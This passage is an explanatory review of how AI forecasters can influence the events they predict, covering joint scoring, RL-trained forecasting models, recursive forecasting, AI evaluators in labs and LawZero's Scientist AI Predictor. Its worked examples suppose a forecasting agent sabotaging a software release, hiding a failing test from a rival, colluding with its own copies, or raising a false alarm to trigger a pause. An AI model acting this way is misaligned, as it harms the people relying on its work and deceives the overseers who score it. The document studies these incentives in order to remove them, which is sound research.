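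If both forecasters give A no chance, the manager takes B and neither forecaster loses anything. But either could gain 0.36 by switching to an honest forecast, because the manager would then take A and the other's forecast would be badly wrong. If both were scored by ordinary Brier loss instead, a forecaster that switched to honesty would raise its own loss from 0.0475 to 0.24, so both would do better to keep lying.

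Hudson proves that with two or more equally informed forecasters, every equilibrium leads the manager to the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and every forecast for that action is honest. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own. Forecasters gain nothing by steering her towards a predictable action, because doing so lowers all their losses equally and leaves the margins between them unchanged.

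Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves the same result, whatever the decision-maker prefers, must score forecasters by their margin over the others. A developer is therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

The guarantee is weaker for actions the manager rejects. Forecaster 1 could put B at 0.3 without penalty as long as the manager still takes A, but a very inaccurate forecast is risky. If B had a 0.5 chance and forecaster 2 put it at zero, forecaster 1 could claim 0.61 for B, make the manager take it, and win by about 0.24. A manager who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the ones she finds acceptable. She never has to take a terrible action to keep the forecasters honest.

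The actions also need enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants without saying what they would order. The forecaster can still influence the meal. For instance, predicting that the diner will not enjoy it might lead them to order something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant solves this, but the list is long. The diner can search it by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining options with the other, so 1,024 options take ten comparisons.

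### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the rule in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately made the test harsh by training the forecasting models so that each update accounted for how the forecast would change the decision, which rewards manipulation.

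With an ordinary score, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but less accurate about the actions as a whole. Her results stopped improving early in training. With scoring by margin, the models became more accurate on both measures and her results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Training each model against a frozen copy of itself reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the reward for it. This makes sense because a model always ties with an identical copy and so gains nothing by changing the action. Training on two slightly different versions of the same model worked faster and reduced the manipulation further. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the decision-maker takes the action the two versions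 disagree about.

These results held when Hudson changed the scoring formula, the number of forecasters and how the decision-maker combined their forecasts. But the models were small and only produced probabilities, so the experiments did not test whether forecasters could collude or act on the event.

### Collusion and copies of one model

Two forecasters cannot both gain by colluding, because their margins always add up to zero, but neither has to lose by it either. If both say plan A has no chance of success, each scores zero, as it would if both were honest. Even a slight shared reason to prefer plan B would therefore make colluding attractive.

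The only protection is that either forecaster could gain 0.36 by breaking the agreement. This should be enough if they compete only once, but it may not be if they compete every week and can punish each other for breaking it.

If the manager averages the forecasts for each plan, Hudson's proof covers only two forecasters, because one honest forecaster in a larger group may be unable to change the manager's mind. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson shows that the result extends to larger groups if the forecasters can act together, because all the others can then jointly expose a false forecast.

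A forecaster might also have a private interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that this is common when companies base decisions on forecasts from their own staff. In the release example, one forecaster can bring about plan B by claiming it has a 0.61 chance, which lowers the forecaster's expected margin by 0.56², or about 0.31. It would make that claim if getting plan B was worth more to it than the lost margin. The company could raise the payments until the forecaster would lose more by lying than it gained, but it would first have to know roughly how much the forecaster had at stake.

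Copies of one AI model raise a different problem, because a model that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does should also expect the copy to give the same forecast. The two will then tie whether or not they are honest, so neither has a reason to be accurate or to break an agreement to lie. Training against a frozen copy avoids this, because each update treats the copy's forecast as fixed. But training cannot ensure that the finished model will still treat its copies' forecasts as fixed when it works alongside them.

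### When the rival knows less

Hudson's proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose forecaster 1 knows the true chances of both plans, while forecaster 2 knows little and puts A at 0.5 and B at 0.55. If forecaster 1 is honest, the manager chooses A. Forecaster 1's expected loss is then 0.24 and forecaster 2's is 0.25, so forecaster 1 wins by only 0.01.

If forecaster 1 instead lowers its forecast for A to 0.5, the manager sees 0.5 for A and forecaster 2's 0.55 for B, so she chooses B. The release will then almost certainly be late. Forecaster 1 honestly reported 0.05 for B, so its expected loss is 0.0475, which beats its rival's 0.2975 by 0.25. Forecaster 1 therefore has an incentive to steer the manager again, this time towards the option its rival understands least.

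This is a serious limitation, because a company often wants to keep an influential forecaster for what it knows. An agent that has worked on a release for weeks will know things that no outside rival does. The company could give the rival the same notes and logs, but the agent may have written them.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring to the related problem of simplifying a detailed forecast for a busy decision-maker. It proves that no scoring rule can in general make a single agent choose the right simplification unless the decision-maker can fully specify how she decides. The paper considers forecasters that are separate output layers, or heads, of one neural network, which share its information and processing. This is a sensible way to equalise information, but the heads may be as likely as copies to anticipate each other's answers.

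### When a forecaster can also act

Joint scoring deals with the influence an agent has through the manager's decision, but it removes only some of the incentive to interfere when the agent can also change the release directly. Suppose the release agent and an outside rival both forecast a 0.6 chance of shipping. If the agent then sabotages the release, both have an expected loss of 0.356, so the agent gains no advantage over the rival.

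But the agent can plan the sabotage before it files its forecast. If it files 0.02 and its rival files 0.6, sabotage gives the agent a loss of 0.0196 and the rival a loss of 0.356, a margin of about 0.34. Under the ordinary Brier loss, the same plan would improve the agent's score by only 0.22. Filing 0.95 and helping the release would give it a margin of 0.12. Scoring by margin therefore rewards sabotage more than the ordinary Brier loss does, as long as the rival does not expect it.

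If the rival expects sabotage and also files 0.02, the agent would do better to file 0.95 and help. The payment therefore rewards the agent for surprising its rival, and gives it a reason to mislead the rival, for example by leaving a failing test out of the notes they share. The rules that Shi and colleagues designed for forecasters who can act are a better fit here, despite their cost.

Boeken and colleagues propose another way to remove the reward for predictability, which needs no rival. In the expected Brier loss, only the term (*f* − *p*)² measures the forecaster's error. If a company observes *n* similar releases under the same plan and a share *p̂* of them ship on time, it can estimate that term as

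(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

If 12 out of 20 releases ship on time, this gives −0.013 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.027 for a forecast of 0.8. Any one estimate can be a little off, but the average over many sets of independent releases approaches the true squared error. An honest forecaster therefore expects zero whether the manager takes plan A or plan B, so it neither gains nor loses by steering her towards B. Any outside interest in B could still give it a reason to do so.

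The method needs at least two comparable cases for each plan taken, so it cannot score a one-off decision. It also assumes that the cases are independent, but an agent with access to the code can make them dependent. For example, an agent working on two releases could forecast 0.5 for each, then finish one and sabotage the other. The estimate would be 0 − 0.25/1 = −0.25, which is better than the zero that an honest forecaster without influence can expect.

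## Language models trained to forecast real events

Most language models trained to forecast real events could not influence the outcomes, because the events were over before the models answered. This kind of training needs no recusal rule, but the difficulties return when someone uses the model to forecast events that are still open.

### From a question to a reward

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a typical way to train a forecasting model. The researchers collected 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close as the forecast date, and used a search service to find news headlines from before then. The 14-billion-parameter model read the question and the headlines, reasoned in writing and gave a probability. A program then looked up how the question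 resolved and set the reward to the negative Brier loss. An answer with no readable probability received −1, the lowest possible reward.

One of the algorithms in the study, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. Suppose four attempts forecast 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happened. Their rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.01, and the average is −0.265. The update makes the reasoning behind the 0.2 less likely and the reasoning behind the other three more likely, especially the 0.9. The 0.9 may have scored well only by luck, but over thousands of questions an overconfident model loses more reward than it gains.

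Even with a proper scoring rule, the update can teach the model to misreport. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's advantage over the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this draws the model towards probabilities proportional to *q*/σ, where *q* is an outcome's true probability and σ is that standard deviation if the outcome occurs. If an event has a 0.8 chance and the attempts cluster around 0.8, σ is about four times as large when the event doesn't happen. The weights are then 0.8/1 and 0.2/4, which pulls the forecast up to 0.94. The 2025 study had observed this overconfidence in practice, with 39.3% of the model's forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale when the division was used, compared with 7.9% without it.

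### What the training achieved

The 2025 study tested its models on 1,265 later questions. The best system, which also trained on about 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven answers to each test question, had a Brier loss of 0.190. The untrained model scored 0.215, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices at the same moments did much better, scoring 0.151.

Ye and colleagues also trained their model to find its own evidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. The model forecast each event on several dates. Each time, it could search a news archive that ended on that date, read articles and run calculations before giving its probabilities. The eventual outcome determined the reward for each forecast.

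On 230 events from March to May 2026, the trained model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the loss sums the squared errors for every possible answer, so the figures cannot be compared with those of the 2025 study. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771.

Better judgement accounted for most of the gain. When the trained and untrained models forecast from the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. The articles it chose were only slightly more useful, lowering other models' loss by 0.011 to 0.016.

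*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) adds a point to the Brier reward for each correct answer on questions where the model has to name the outcome itself. The Brier reward alone gave the model little incentive to attempt hard questions, because a correct guess at low confidence barely improves the score.

### Keeping the future out of the evidence

A resolved question is useful only if the answer is not already available to the model. Later information can reach the model, which researchers call temporal leakage. The model's training data may be more recent than the event, or a search tool may return a misdated article. The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a dataset built in June includes a resolved question about whether a minister will resign by December, the minister has probably already resigned.

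The researchers in the 2025 study guarded against each of these problems in their test set. Every forecast date came after the last training question had resolved. They kept only questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset, and used another model to discard questions whose headlines revealed later information.

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues saved about 10,100 web pages for each question in October 2025 and let agents search only those pages. This could not remove what a model had learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October.

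Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore what they know and models that actually lack the knowledge. *TEMPO* (2026) tries to train models not to use evidence from after the forecast date, by checking the date of each piece of evidence they use. A group of attempts earns a reward for accuracy only if none of them uses later evidence. If each attempt in a group of eight has a 5% chance of using it, only 66% of groups qualify. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) estimates how much such leakage has improved a model's score on older questions and corrects the score, rather than trying to prevent the leakage.

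Leakage makes a forecaster look better than it is, but it does not give the forecaster any influence over the event.

### How accurate the best systems are now

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best humans. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions in this comparison are two years old.

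Metaculus avoids that problem by giving people and AI systems the same open questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. The four best individual forecasters this summer were still human. The gap between the professionals and the bot team had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

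Market prices are harder to beat. Some ForecastBench questions include the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had clearly improved on that price.

### Why settled events need no recusal rule

Once an event is over, a forecast cannot change its outcome. Every attempt at the question is scored against the same outcome, so one attempt can beat the others only by forecasting better, and a model that tried to manipulate the result would gain nothing. Nobody has to work out who can influence the outcome, as Kalshi does, or rely on the forecaster to declare a conflict.

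This protection has two gaps. A model that can write to the file of answers can still tamper with it. And an agent that expects a question about an event can influence the event before it is settled. For example, the release agent could sabotage a release in March because it expects its developer to ask in April whether the release shipped. For an agent that acts, the questions should therefore also be about events it had no part in.

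Settled questions are also scarce, because each new model is trained on more recent data, which can include the answers to older questions. Live questions are more plentiful. Han and colleagues collected about 2,000 candidate questions a day and kept 500, with no risk of leakage because nobody knew the answers yet. Switching from settled to live questions therefore prevents leakage but removes the guarantee that the model can't influence the outcome.

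### What comes back with live questions

Before training, Han and colleagues filter their questions to keep those that are safe to publish and have meaningful, publicly verifiable outcomes. They do not check whether the model or its readers could affect the event. That is reasonable for a model that only searches the web and whose forecasts are stored until the next evening. It would not be enough if somebody published the forecasts, because the forecasts could then change events in all the ways described earlier.

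Some AI forecasters already trade on their predictions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that one founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such a trader has a financial stake in the event, and its orders move a price that other people treat as a forecast.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded small models for matching the current Polymarket price on 512 heavily traded questions, which avoids waiting for the questions to resolve. If the owner of such a model also traded on its forecasts, each trade would move the price towards the forecast and raise the reward, whatever the event's actual probability.

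The original problem returns in full when an agent can change the event directly. Comparing attempts with each other does not solve it, because an attempt that forecasts failure and sabotages the release still scores better than attempts that forecast 0.6. Joint scoring has the same weakness when a forecaster can influence the event.

### What training on the past leaves undecided

A developer might train a model only on settled events and then use it on live ones. Hudson warns that such a model may start to exploit its influence on outcomes once it detects that influence. Its training would have neither rewarded nor discouraged this. As in Rubi and Johannes's comparison, a model that acts to make its forecasts come true looks the same on past events as one that reports its best estimate.

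The training data cannot settle whether a model would exploit its influence on events, and this argument gives no estimate of how often one would. To do so, the model would need to have learned something like a goal of being right, rather than a habit of weighing evidence. It would also need to recognise its influence and know how to use it. Training on old news seems at least as likely to produce the habit as the goal, but the developer cannot tell which one the model has learned by testing its accuracy on more old news. The Scientist AI Predictor is one attempt to design a forecaster without such a goal.

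Hudson also points out that competition between companies can favor systems that influence outcomes, even if training does not. Forecasting companies already compare their systems on live leaderboards. A system whose published forecasts helped bring about the predicted results would rise in the rankings, and its developer might keep it for its ranking without knowing why it did well. The effect is probably tiny on questions about inflation or foreign elections, because few people with power over the outcome will have read the forecast.

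### Scoring a model on its own next forecast

Live training is slow when a question takes months to resolve. It may also teach the model bad habits if the developer rewards the most convincing-looking answers to long-range questions without ever waiting for the outcomes. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in April 2026, describes a way to reward the model sooner, in which the model predicts at each step what it will forecast at the next step.

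Suppose a model forecasts the chance that a certain candidate wins an election on 7 November. Its reward is the negative squared error of that forecast.

| Date | What the model predicts | Forecast | Loss, and when the developer can compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 0.55 | (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0025, in September |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 0.60 | (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01, in October |
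| 7 October | The result | 0.70 | (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09, after the candidate wins |

The model receives each reward within about a month, but the real result still affects every forecast in the chain. If the model's October forecast will be honest, its best prediction in September is the average of the forecasts it might give in October. For example, if a debate is equally likely to raise the candidate's chance to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, the average is 0.6, which is also the candidate's chance of winning as of September. The same reasoning links the August forecast to the September one.

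Errors can build up along the chain of forecasts. If the model expects each later forecast to be two points too optimistic, and adds two points of its own, the bias grows with every step. Arun expects training to correct this, since each biased forecast produces a visible error a month later. No experiments have tested the proposal, so how quickly training would correct the bias is unknown.

Arun limits the method to questions whose resolution the forecast does not substantially affect. The release example from the discussion of joint scoring shows why. In that example, the best-scoring public forecast was 0.8, although the honest one was 0.6. If the last forecast in a chain is public, the model will forecast 0.8. The earlier forecasts only have to predict that number, so they will also be 0.8, with zero loss. The chain would look perfectly consistent, but every forecast in it would be wrong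 instead of only the last one.

In Arun's example, AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. The system predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, so it speeds up too. The forecast is accurate largely because the companies believed it.

The problem becomes harder if the model does other work between forecasts. An agent that predicts in August and works on the release until September can change both the release and how its September copy will assess it. The developer could use the model only for forecasting, but Arun acknowledges that this would waste much of its usefulness over several months. The developer must also keep control of the rewards until the last step. Otherwise, the final forecasts would be shaped to suit whoever controls the rewards by then, and so would all the earlier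 forecasts, which depend on the final ones. Arun therefore advises against relying on the method to predict an AI takeover.

### Forecasters inside AI laboratories

In June 2026 the economist Jason Abaluck proposed putting AI forecasters inside the leading AI companies. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) describes an outside agency that would run several models, called evaluators, that could read but not change each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would separately forecast the chance of specific disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. For example, it might estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people within a year of a certain model's release. If the forecasts were too high, the regulator would normally pause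 development until they came down.

Read-only access gives the evaluators knowledge without operational control, which is hard to arrange in prediction markets. The evaluators would run on secure machines with no outgoing network connection. Only their probabilities, and sealed explanations for the regulator, would leave those machines.

The evaluator's probabilities could stop a company's work. This influence is deliberate, because the purpose of a warning is to prevent a disaster. It becomes a problem if the evaluator also has a stake in being accurate.

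An evaluator can gain from a false alarm if its forecast can trigger a pause. Suppose a forecast above 10% triggers a pause, and the evaluator believes the risk is 5%. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.0475. If the evaluator says 11%, the company pauses and the condition "if the company carries on as planned" no longer holds, so the agency would have to cancel the question and the evaluator would lose nothing. If the agency scored the forecast anyway and the pause cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss would be about 0.013, which is still lower than for the honest forecast.

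Abaluck would check the evaluators' accuracy without waiting for a disaster by testing them on more frequent events, such as model releases and benchmark results. But a pause would affect many of those events too. An evaluator could forecast a 2% chance that a flagship model will come out by June, then report a disaster risk high enough to delay its release.

The agency can avoid this conflict of interest by scoring the evaluators only before their forecasts can trigger a pause. They would then have influence over the outcome but no score that depends on it, like a judge who sells shares in a company before hearing its case. The agency would lose its ongoing check on their accuracy unless it kept scoring similar models whose forecasts had no regulatory effect.

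Evaluators may have other stakes, because they would run on models from the companies they judge. An evaluator built on one company's model might favour that company or judge its rivals harshly. Abaluck worries mainly that models will collude or leak trade secrets, and recommends evaluators of varied origin whose identity the companies do not know, which should also reduce favouritism. Companies or their models might also hide information from the evaluators. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties but doubts that these could entirely stop a model from hiding code.

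The quality of the forecasts is also uncertain. Every disaster forecast in Abaluck's scheme is conditional, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

### A filter for questions

Existing filters for forecasting questions mostly look for unclear wording, unreliable resolutions and leaked answers. A developer could add four checks for influence, in this order:

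1. Is the event over and its official record final, and did the model have no part in it? If so, score the forecast, subject to the usual checks for leakage.
2. Before the question resolves, could the model, a copy of it or another agent that shares its reward change the event or the record? If so, do not score the forecast.
3. Could the people who own the model or benefit from its score decide the event? If so, do not score the forecast.
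4. Will anyone who can affect the event see the forecast, or a trade based on it, before the question resolves? If so, seal the forecast until then or leave it unscored.

A live question that gets through the last three checks can count towards the score. The table applies the filter to five questions.

| Question | What matters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nigeria's university lecturers call a national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025? | The event is over and the model had no part in it | Score |
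| Will tomorrow's high in Dallas be 84–85°F? | The model can only search, and nobody sees its forecast | Score |
| Will a certain candidate win next month's election? | A newspaper wants to publish the forecast | Seal until the polls close, or do not score |
| Will the software release ship by Friday? | The model is working on the release | Do not score |
| Will the model's developer launch its next flagship model by 31 March? | The developer chooses the date | Do not score |

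Liptay and colleagues report a forecasting question about whether Nigerian lecturers would strike during a set period. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took a union leader's threats at face value and put the chance at 72%, while the researchers' best system put it at 30%. The lecturers had begun a two-week warning strike just before the period, but they suspended it on 22 October and no strike that met the question's terms followed. The agent's loss was therefore 0.52 and the other system's was 0.09. The difference is useful feedback on judgement, and neither system could have lowered its loss by interfering in the dispute.

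The Dallas question passes because the model cannot influence the outcome. Someone who has bet on the outcome could still heat the sensor, as someone may have done in Paris. That would corrupt the model's reward without giving the model a reason to misbehave.

The launch question fails the third check, even though a company is very unlikely to delay a flagship model to improve its score on one question. It is easier to see who controls the date than to estimate how tempted they are to change it, and a judge who owns one share must step aside for the same reason. The question may well fail the second check too, because copies of the model may be writing code for its successor. Dropping one question from a set of thousands loses very little, and the developer can still ask the model for the forecast without scoring it.

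A rival company's model could be scored on the same question if its forecast stayed sealed and the rival had no say in the launch. The developer therefore has to run the filter on each pairing of model and question, and again whenever a model gains new access. The model being scored should not run the filter, since it could improve its average score by rejecting the most uncertain questions. Han and colleagues already use a separate language model to screen questions before the forecaster sees them. That model could also run these checks if it had an accurate list of what the forecaster can reach.

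## The Scientist AI Predictor and training without reward for effects

Filtering out questions whose outcomes a forecaster can influence works only if someone knows everything it can influence. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose that training never reward a system for the effects of its answers. This rule doesn't require anyone to know what the system can influence.

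The Predictor is the central part of Scientist AI, a system under development at LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit. It takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its answers can influence events because people can read them and act on them, but training it without reward for those effects is meant to leave it with no stake in them.

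### Recording who said what

Language models first learn by predicting the next word of human text. Bengio and colleagues worry that the models also pick up the writers' aims, such as persuading people or protecting themselves. They propose labelling the text before training. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven results count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, without labelling the claim true or false.

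The Predictor must also consider whether someone made each claim because it is true. Suppose a manager, two engineers and a customer all write that a release shipped on Friday. The simplest explanation for all four messages is that it did ship. If the manager often announces releases early, the manager's message is weaker evidence. The Predictor can then estimate whether the release shipped, rather than imitate what an employee would write about it.

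Bengio and colleagues set requirements for this labelling but do not provide a program that does it. A program that mistakenly treated the release log as a direct measurement would put any false entry into the training data as a fact. If the program instead recorded only that the log read "shipped", the Predictor could still assign some probability to someone having edited the log.

### What training may use

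The training target is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to each statement, given a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset of *n* records. Bengio and colleagues write it as Pₙ(*y* | *x*), the probability of statement *y* in context *x*. The training objective, J(Q), measures how far a Predictor Q is from this target. It is zero if Q matches Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. The dataset is too large for anyone to calculate Pₙ exactly, so training can only approach it.

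Because the dataset is fixed, the later effects of the Predictor's answers cannot change J. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the problem to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. If only predictions about past tournaments counted, the player would gain nothing by throwing the match.

The rule also covers how developers choose between versions of the Predictor. They may not rank versions by the real or predicted effects of using them, including how accurate each version turned out to be in use. They may add the observed outcomes to a larger dataset, but only for a later training run.

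The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks. In the earlier release example, publishing a forecast of 0.8 raised the real chance of shipping to 0.68. An accurate Predictor would therefore answer 0.68 if asked what would happen after people read 0.8. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number *q* that satisfies

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(*q*)),

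where do(*q*) means that the Scaffold publishes *q*. In the release example the answer is 0.6. In the example of the possible bank run, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation, and the Scaffold could choose 0.1 under a written rule that prefers the safest. As Heitzig points out, the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts has only moved from the Predictor to the Scaffold. But people can at least read and check the Scaffold's rule.

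### A mirror test for steering

Bengio and colleagues also state their rule mathematically, as a requirement that training treat equally likely futures alike. They illustrate it with a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be upward, that becomes the actual probability. The Predictor could therefore steer the counter towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

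Swapping up and down everywhere tests for this. A Predictor with no preference between the two directions should give mirror-image forecasts, so if it forecasts 75% at −5, it must forecast 25% at 5. The steering Predictor fails the test because it forecasts 75% at both.

Steering towards zero would pass the mirror test, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because zero is its own mirror image. A reward for making the counter predictable would also pass. Publishing 75% and publishing 25% are mirror images, and each gives an expected Brier loss of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for publishing 50%. An agent that sabotages a release to improve its accuracy score is also seeking predictability, so the mirror test alone would not exclude its incentive, and the explicit ban on scoring published answers is needed to do so.

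### What the theorem bounds

Even without reward for effects, training might produce a harmful Predictor by accident. The main theorem limits how likely this is for a Predictor that works behind a guardrail. Before publishing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is published and if it is withheld. If publishing adds too much risk, the Scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that publishing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer.

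Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, despite the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal values of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

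probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

In the proof, the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands cannot be higher. If R were one in ten million and C were 100, the limit would be one in 100,000. If C were instead ten million, the limit would be 1 and the theorem would rule nothing out. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and Bengio and colleagues give only informal arguments that C and R are small.

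They expect C to be small because training never uses the effects of an answer, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose a Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

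Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. All 10,000 errors could come from a single tendency, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly. If 1% of Predictors had that tendency, 1% would be dangerous. A developer could look for such Predictors among those with similar values of J, and finding many would show that R is not small. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that R is small, partly because untrained networks almost never score as well as trained ones, so nobody can sample the bands of J that matter most.

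The guardrail also checks one answer at a time. If each of 1,000 answers raised the odds of harm by 1%, and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that, even with a perfect Predictor, the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable. They measure danger by Pₙ, so a hazard with no sign in the data does not count. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or a forecast that only slightly influences one software release.

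### Influence that pays through selection

Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments illustrate why the ban has to cover choosing between versions as well as training them. In one forecasting test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best forecast is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. This false forecast adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step, though it makes the next step easier to predict.

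With ordinary training, the learners learned to predict zero. When Krueger and colleagues added the same outer loop as in the game, learners in large populations often gave the false forecast instead. Influence could raise a learner's score even when the loop compared learners on a single step. The researchers suggest that a learner that acts to make its next step easier has probably done the same on the previous step, so the score the loop measures already includes the benefit.

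The failures without an outer loop were less general. The simple learning algorithm had failed in 3 of 5 runs. In a larger set, it failed in 10 of 30, and only when the researchers chose starting conditions that made failure possible.

The news simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, and they visit more often if they like what the recommender shows them. The recommender's score is its accuracy at predicting clicks. An outer loop with 20 learners made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The outer loop increased this unwanted change only among learners that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate learners changed their users less with the outer loop than without it. In this simulation, at least, a learner had to be fairly accurate before selection could reward its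 influence on users.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy of rotating learners among copies of the environment worked well in both small tests, with some exceptions in the game, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with only ten learners and selection after every step. In the news simulation, rotation did not noticeably slow the change in users. The researchers had doubted it would work here, because the audiences in different copies come to differ and a recommender that has adapted to one may do badly with another. Without the outer loop, rotation mainly made the recommenders learn less well.

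### Keeping last quarter's best predictor

Swapping also doesn't stop a forecast from changing the event it predicts. Suppose a company trains three predictors on the same fixed dataset from different random starting points. The dataset contains little about a new product, so one predictor gives each of the product's releases a 0.1 chance of shipping on time, another gives 0.5, and the third gives 0.9. Each predictor serves a different office, which handles 100 of these releases in a quarter.

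If nobody saw the forecasts, half the releases would ship on time. But managers move engineers towards releases with high forecasts and away from those with low ones, so raising a forecast by ten points raises the real chance of an on-time release by eight points.

| Forecast | Chance of shipping once managers see it | Expected Brier loss | Expected loss if nobody had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.154 | 0.41 |
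| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.154 | 0.41 |

At the end of the quarter, the company keeps the predictor with the lowest loss. This will almost certainly be one of the two extreme predictors, and the one that caused most releases to be late is as likely to be kept as the one that caused most to be on time. No training step rewarded influence, and none of the predictors needed any aim beyond answering the question. If the company trains slightly different copies of the kept predictor and repeats the process every quarter, selection will keep favouring predictors that influence releases.

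Moving the predictors between offices would not change the result, because each one's score would still improve on the same release it forecasts. The ban on choosing versions by their accuracy in use prevents that result. The three would score about the same on the fixed dataset, so the company would have no reason to prefer an extreme one. The company could also compare them on forecasts it had kept hidden, as with a counterfactual oracle. The 0.5 predictor would then score best, as the last column shows.

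Retraining on the new results is less harmful in this case. Suppose the company keeps the predictor that forecasts 0.9, and 82% of releases ship. A successor trained only on this rate would forecast 0.82, and 75.6% would then ship. The next successor's forecast would lead to about 70.5%. The error shrinks each time because the real chance moves less than the forecast does. A successor that was also given the forecasts the managers had seen could estimate the effect directly by comparing the three offices.

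Real data are seldom so simple. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model can learn about people who react to its predictions. In one example, German job centres offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training makes them more likely to find work. The more people the predictions affect, the weaker the guarantee that the model's results will carry over to everyone else. In the worst case, people's reactions make the predictions come true in the trial but false in the wider population.

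### The Predictor inside an agent

The theorem does not cover agents built on the Predictor, although Bengio and colleagues intend the Scaffold to search for information, use tools and perhaps take other actions. They want any goals to appear in the Scaffold's code, where people can inspect them, but those goals could still be bad.

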